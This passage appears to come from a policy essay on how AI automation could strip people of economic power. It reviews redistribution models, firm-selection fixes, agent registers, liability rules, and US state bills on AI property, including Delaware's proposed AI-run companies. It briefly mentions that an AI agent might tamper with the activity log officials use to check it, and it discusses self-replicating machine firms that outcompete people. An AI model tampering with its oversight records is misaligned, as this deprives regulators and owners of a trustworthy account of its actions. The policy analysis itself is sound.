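Some owners might support redistribution out of self-interest. *Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy* (Saint-Paul, 2025) models an economy in which people buy one unit of each good, starting with necessities, until their money runs out. Each good has an owner who can mass-produce it. Replacing skilled employees with AI saves owners money but eliminates the middle class that bought luxuries.

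Suppose each person still earns 100 from unskilled work, and each good costs 0.40 to make and sells for 1. Without redistribution, people can buy the first 100 goods. A tax of one third on profits pays for a basic income of 25:

| Per person | No tax | Profit tax of one third |
|---|---|---|
| Basic income | 0 | 25 |
| Number of goods bought | 100 | 125 |
| Owner's profit on each good, after tax | 0.60 | 0.40 |
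| All owners' profits, after tax | 60 | 50 |

The owner of the 125th good would choose this tax rate, because a lower one would leave people unable to afford the product. The owners of the 25 luxuries gain 10 between them, but the owners of the 100 necessities lose 20. Saint-Paul shows that if owners compete to pay politicians for the policy they want, the owners of the necessities win and redistribution falls to zero.

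Owners could also preserve their customers' purchasing power by restricting AI and continuing to employ skilled people. Saint-Paul finds that an owner who controlled policy alone would usually prefer AI with a basic income, if the government could collect enough tax to pay for it. When owners lobby against one another, they keep the restrictions only if they expect heavy redistribution under AI.

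The argument is weakest when people can no longer earn anything, which is when they need it most. In the model, people always earn something from unskilled work, and the tax recycles the profits from what they spend. If those earnings fell to zero, firms would sell nothing to people and have no profits to tax. In a real economy, firms could still profit by selling to one another, but a steelworks with no human customers would have no commercial reason to pay for a basic income. Even a firm that sells to households would prefer its competitors to pay the tax. Owners might therefore support redistribution early on, while most of them still depended on ordinary people's spending.

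### Changing what firms compete for

Pueyo doubts that setting minimum standards and leaving the rest to competition would be enough, because governments might not be able to control a mass of firms and machines that keep evolving. He wants to change the direction of selection so that demand for a firm's products rises with the wages it pays and falls with the resources it uses.

One tool Pueyo suggests is the common good balance sheet, part of Christian Felber's "common good economy". It scores a firm's social and environmental performance on indicators that the public helps to design, and ideally independent auditors check the results. Customers and public agencies can then favour firms with high scores. Pueyo would add an indicator for how dangerous a firm's software is.

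The advantage need not be large. In the earlier example, the firms that spent 1% of their capital a year on serving people would keep pace with the rest if tax relief or extra orders added the same amount to their funds. If the added amount were larger, selection would favour the firms that serve people.

If households had little to spend, governments would have to provide most of this advantage. A government that acted alone would pay more for some goods, or collect less tax. Firms would also learn to raise their scores without behaving better, as scientists did with publication counts, so the indicators would need frequent revision.

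O'Neill and colleagues want a broader change. They belong to the post-growth movement, which argues that rich countries should stop pursuing GDP growth. They want firms and AI systems to "satisfice", meaning to meet several basic needs at once within environmental limits, without pushing any single goal to the extreme. Under their proposal, governments would cap data centres' energy use or the computing power available to AI, and tax environmental damage.

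A cap would limit how much land, water and energy an automated economy could take from people, but it wouldn't by itself change which firms win. In Ely and Szentes's model, the electricity supply is fixed from the start, yet machines that only reproduce still take over. If governments auctioned permits under the cap, the fastest-growing firms might outbid everyone else, although the auction would raise money for people. A country with a strict cap would lose data centres to countries without one.

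O'Neill and colleagues propose turning the leading AI laboratories into not-for-profit organisations with collective ownership, or creating an international one modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. This would reduce the pressure to maximise profit. But a nonprofit can also reinvest everything it earns, so the change would help only if the public could enforce the organisation's purpose and make it hand over some of its earnings.

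They also favor AI tools that help people with particular problems over agents that make decisions for them. A ban on agents would prevent fully automated firms, but it would probably be the most expensive of these rules for a country to adopt alone.

### Slowing down copying

Rules on copying could work even if people had no purchasing power. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a register in which every AI agent has an identifiable legal person behind it. An agent working only for itself could not register. An agent that lost its owner would lose its authority when its credentials expired or it missed a check-in, and participating systems would then refuse to deal with it. Unregistered firms could still trade with each other, so the scheme would work only if banks, power companies and other essential suppliers took part.

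A requirement to register each new version could slow selection. With daily rounds, the variant with a 1% advantage took less than two years to win half of a firm's budget. If each round had to wait 30 days for approval, the same variant would take 57 years. The approval would have to cover changes to agents inside firms, not just the firms themselves, because the fastest copying happens among those agents.

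Such a rule would take away much of the advantage a firm gains over slower rivals by improving its agents every day. Governments could reduce this loss by letting firms copy an approved version freely and reviewing only altered ones. A register could hold a digital fingerprint of each approved version, so that a supplier could refuse service to an agent that didn't match. Competition is less likely to weaken this check, because firms also want to avoid accidental copying errors. But firms would want exceptions for deliberate changes, and a fingerprint can't show whether the approved version was safe.

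Liability law can also discourage owners from copying their companies. In an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities*, 2026), Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank points out that owners could create AI companies at almost no cost and divide their business among them. If an owner splits $10 million evenly among 100 companies, someone who suffers $5 million of damage from one of them can recover only $100,000. Zucca would add up liability across all companies under the same control, so that owners could no longer escape responsibility by making more copies.

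### Making unchecked AI expensive

Buyers need reliable information to avoid harmful systems. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that AI work is becoming cheaper much faster than people's ability to check it is improving, so firms have reason to use AI without checking its work.

Suppose it costs $4 to check a job properly, and an unchecked job has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10,000 of damage. The expected damage is $10, so checking is worthwhile for society. But if the firm pays only 5% of the damage, skipping the check costs it 50 cents on average and saves $4. It has reason to check only if it pays at least 40% of the damage. A firm that checks anyway has higher costs than its rivals, so until the law changes, selection favours firms that skip the check.

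Catalini and colleagues would make firms liable for rare disasters and have governments treat the means of verification as public goods. They warn against relying on AI to check AI, because both systems may miss the same errors. Zucca raises a similar problem with insurance, because when many companies use the same model, one defect can harm all their customers at once. If the law requires a company to hold enough capital to survive 99.5% of years, a failure expected once in 1,000 years falls outside the requirement. He therefore wants model developers to hold capital and pay for the harm that defects in their models cause.

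These rules would raise prices in the country that adopted them and might drive some AI businesses abroad. They would also favour large developers that could afford the capital. But a country could apply them to everything sold within its borders, including imports, as long as foreign firms still wanted its customers. It would have less leverage if its people had little to spend.

To respond in time, governments would also need to know how much influence people are losing. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP separately from those of labour and capital, the proportion of major company decisions that AI makes, and how much money AI systems spend without supervision. Collecting these figures wouldn't restrict any firm, so competition would do little to undermine it, though firms might hide how much they had automated.

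### May an AI system own property?

Current law generally treats AI systems as tools, products or services that can't own assets, according to *Would You Marry Superintelligence?* (2026). Several US states have begun to put this into statute, including Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). That article still listed a Tennessee bill as pending at the end of June 2026, but a forum post, *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, counts Tennessee among four states with such laws. Oklahoma's House passed a bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026.

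Some of the bills deal directly with economic power. Ohio's House Bill 469 would prevent AI systems from owning or controlling property, or serving as a company's director or manager, according to the legislature's official analysis. Anything an AI system appeared to own would belong to the person responsible for it. A Missouri bill has similar provisions. According to KBIA's *Missouri legislators are concerned about artificial intelligence, want regulations* (2026), the state's Chamber of Commerce objected that unclear definitions would invite lawsuits and discourage investment, a usual drawback when a state regulates alone.

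Delaware may move in the other direction. A draft of the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026) would create the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC), managed by an AI agent. According to Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026), an AIC could own property, sign contracts and go to court in its own name, without directors or employees. The bill awaits the legislature's return in January 2027 and would start with a 30-month trial under a committee of officials and their appointees.

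An AIC would need to have exactly one owner, called its member, who puts in capital and receives the profits. The member would generally not be liable for the company's debts, unless the member left it short of capital or used it to break the law. In the trial, members must be Delaware companies or similar entities and must be able to shut the AI agent down.

The draft also limits reproduction by barring an AIC from being the member of another AIC, which would stop one from directly setting up a line of descendants. But the definition of a member doesn't exclude an ordinary company that an AIC owns, so legislators may need to close this indirect route.

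Delaware Secretary of State Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez and entrepreneur John Nay argued in Fortune (2026) that a ban would fail, and that a legal form would give people harmed by AI a specific entity to bring claims against. Critics quoted in WHYY's *Legal experts question who's liable as Delaware pursues AI-run companies idea* doubt that anyone needs AI-run companies and fear that owners would use them to avoid liability. House Oversight Committee Chairman James Comer raises the same concern in TechRadar's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run an entire business* and warns of possible federal legislation. Fasken adds that an AI agent might be able to tamper with the activity log that officials would use to check it.

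Competition between states may matter more than any of these arguments. Fasken reports that company fees and taxes bring Delaware more than $2 billion a year, about a third of its revenue, and that Texas and Nevada have been drawing companies away. The secretary of state has acknowledged that the proposal is partly motivated by revenue from AICs. A state that bans AI-run companies gives up such fees and may not keep the companies out.

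Gervais and Nay explained in *Ensuring AI-run businesses follow the law* (2023) that American courts govern a company's internal affairs by the rules of the state where it was formed. A single permissive state could therefore let AI-run companies operate across the country. Gervais and Nay also pointed out that some states already allow a limited liability company to have no members, for example after the last one dies. According to *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026), an AI system without an owner can't set up a corporation under existing rules, because corporations need legal persons to manage them. The paper considers a limited liability company without members possible only in theory.

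Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, oppose companies run only by machines and argue that almost any rights for AI would lead towards human disempowerment. They want every AI system to be registered, to be under a human's control, and to make decisions that people can read in court. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) suggests that legal personhood could instead help control agents whose owners nobody can find. Courts can already seize a ship when its owner is out of reach, and with similar powers they could seize an agent's money or software.

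Neither approach would prevent the problem Pueyo describes. A firm can legally have human owners and never pay them. It can also belong to a foundation that has no owners, even if no AI system holds property. To keep wealth with people, the law would have to trace ownership through every company to living people or a public body, and require payments to them. Courts could punish breaches by freezing a firm's bank accounts or cancelling its registration, but only while people controlled the courts.

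### Slower growth and stronger governments

Opponents of these rules can rightly object that they could slow growth. O'Neill and colleagues describe the "effective accelerationists", who believe that growth produces everything good and that free markets are the best way to organise a technological society. Even people who reject this view may want faster growth because it could bring new medicines and cheap goods. In the example with a 30% return, a country that gave people 68% of output would be much worse off after 25 years than one that gave them 25%.

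The more value a rule sacrifices, the more firms gain by evading it. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to delegate decisions to AI even where the law is meant to prevent it, and countries with strict limits to fall behind those without them. They therefore see such limits mainly as stopgaps that would need international coordination. Pueyo would first change trade agreements so that democracies control the global market. This would be a large task because countries already compete for the same firms.

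Redistribution could also leave people dependent on the state. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with countries that live on oil revenue, whose governments need little from their citizens and can often ignore them. A government that taxed automated firms and paid everyone an income would gain economic power over its voters. If AI systems also replaced soldiers and police officers, the government would have less to fear from protests or officials who refused its orders.

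Giving each citizen shares instead of a monthly payment could reduce this danger, because a government can stop payments more easily than it can confiscate shares. But many people might sell their shares and end up with nothing, so the law might have to forbid sales. It would also need to give citizens voting rights in the company, or managers could keep the profits.

Kulveit and colleagues would also strengthen democracy with faster, more representative decision-making and AI delegates that argue for people's interests. They suggest making AI systems' outputs understandable to people, which would help voters and courts check what governments and firms were doing, though it would slow governments and firms down. Pueyo warns that such changes may have to come well before AI outperforms people at everything, because dependence on automated firms could make the changes impossible later. Voters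 have the most bargaining power while governments still need their taxes and work.
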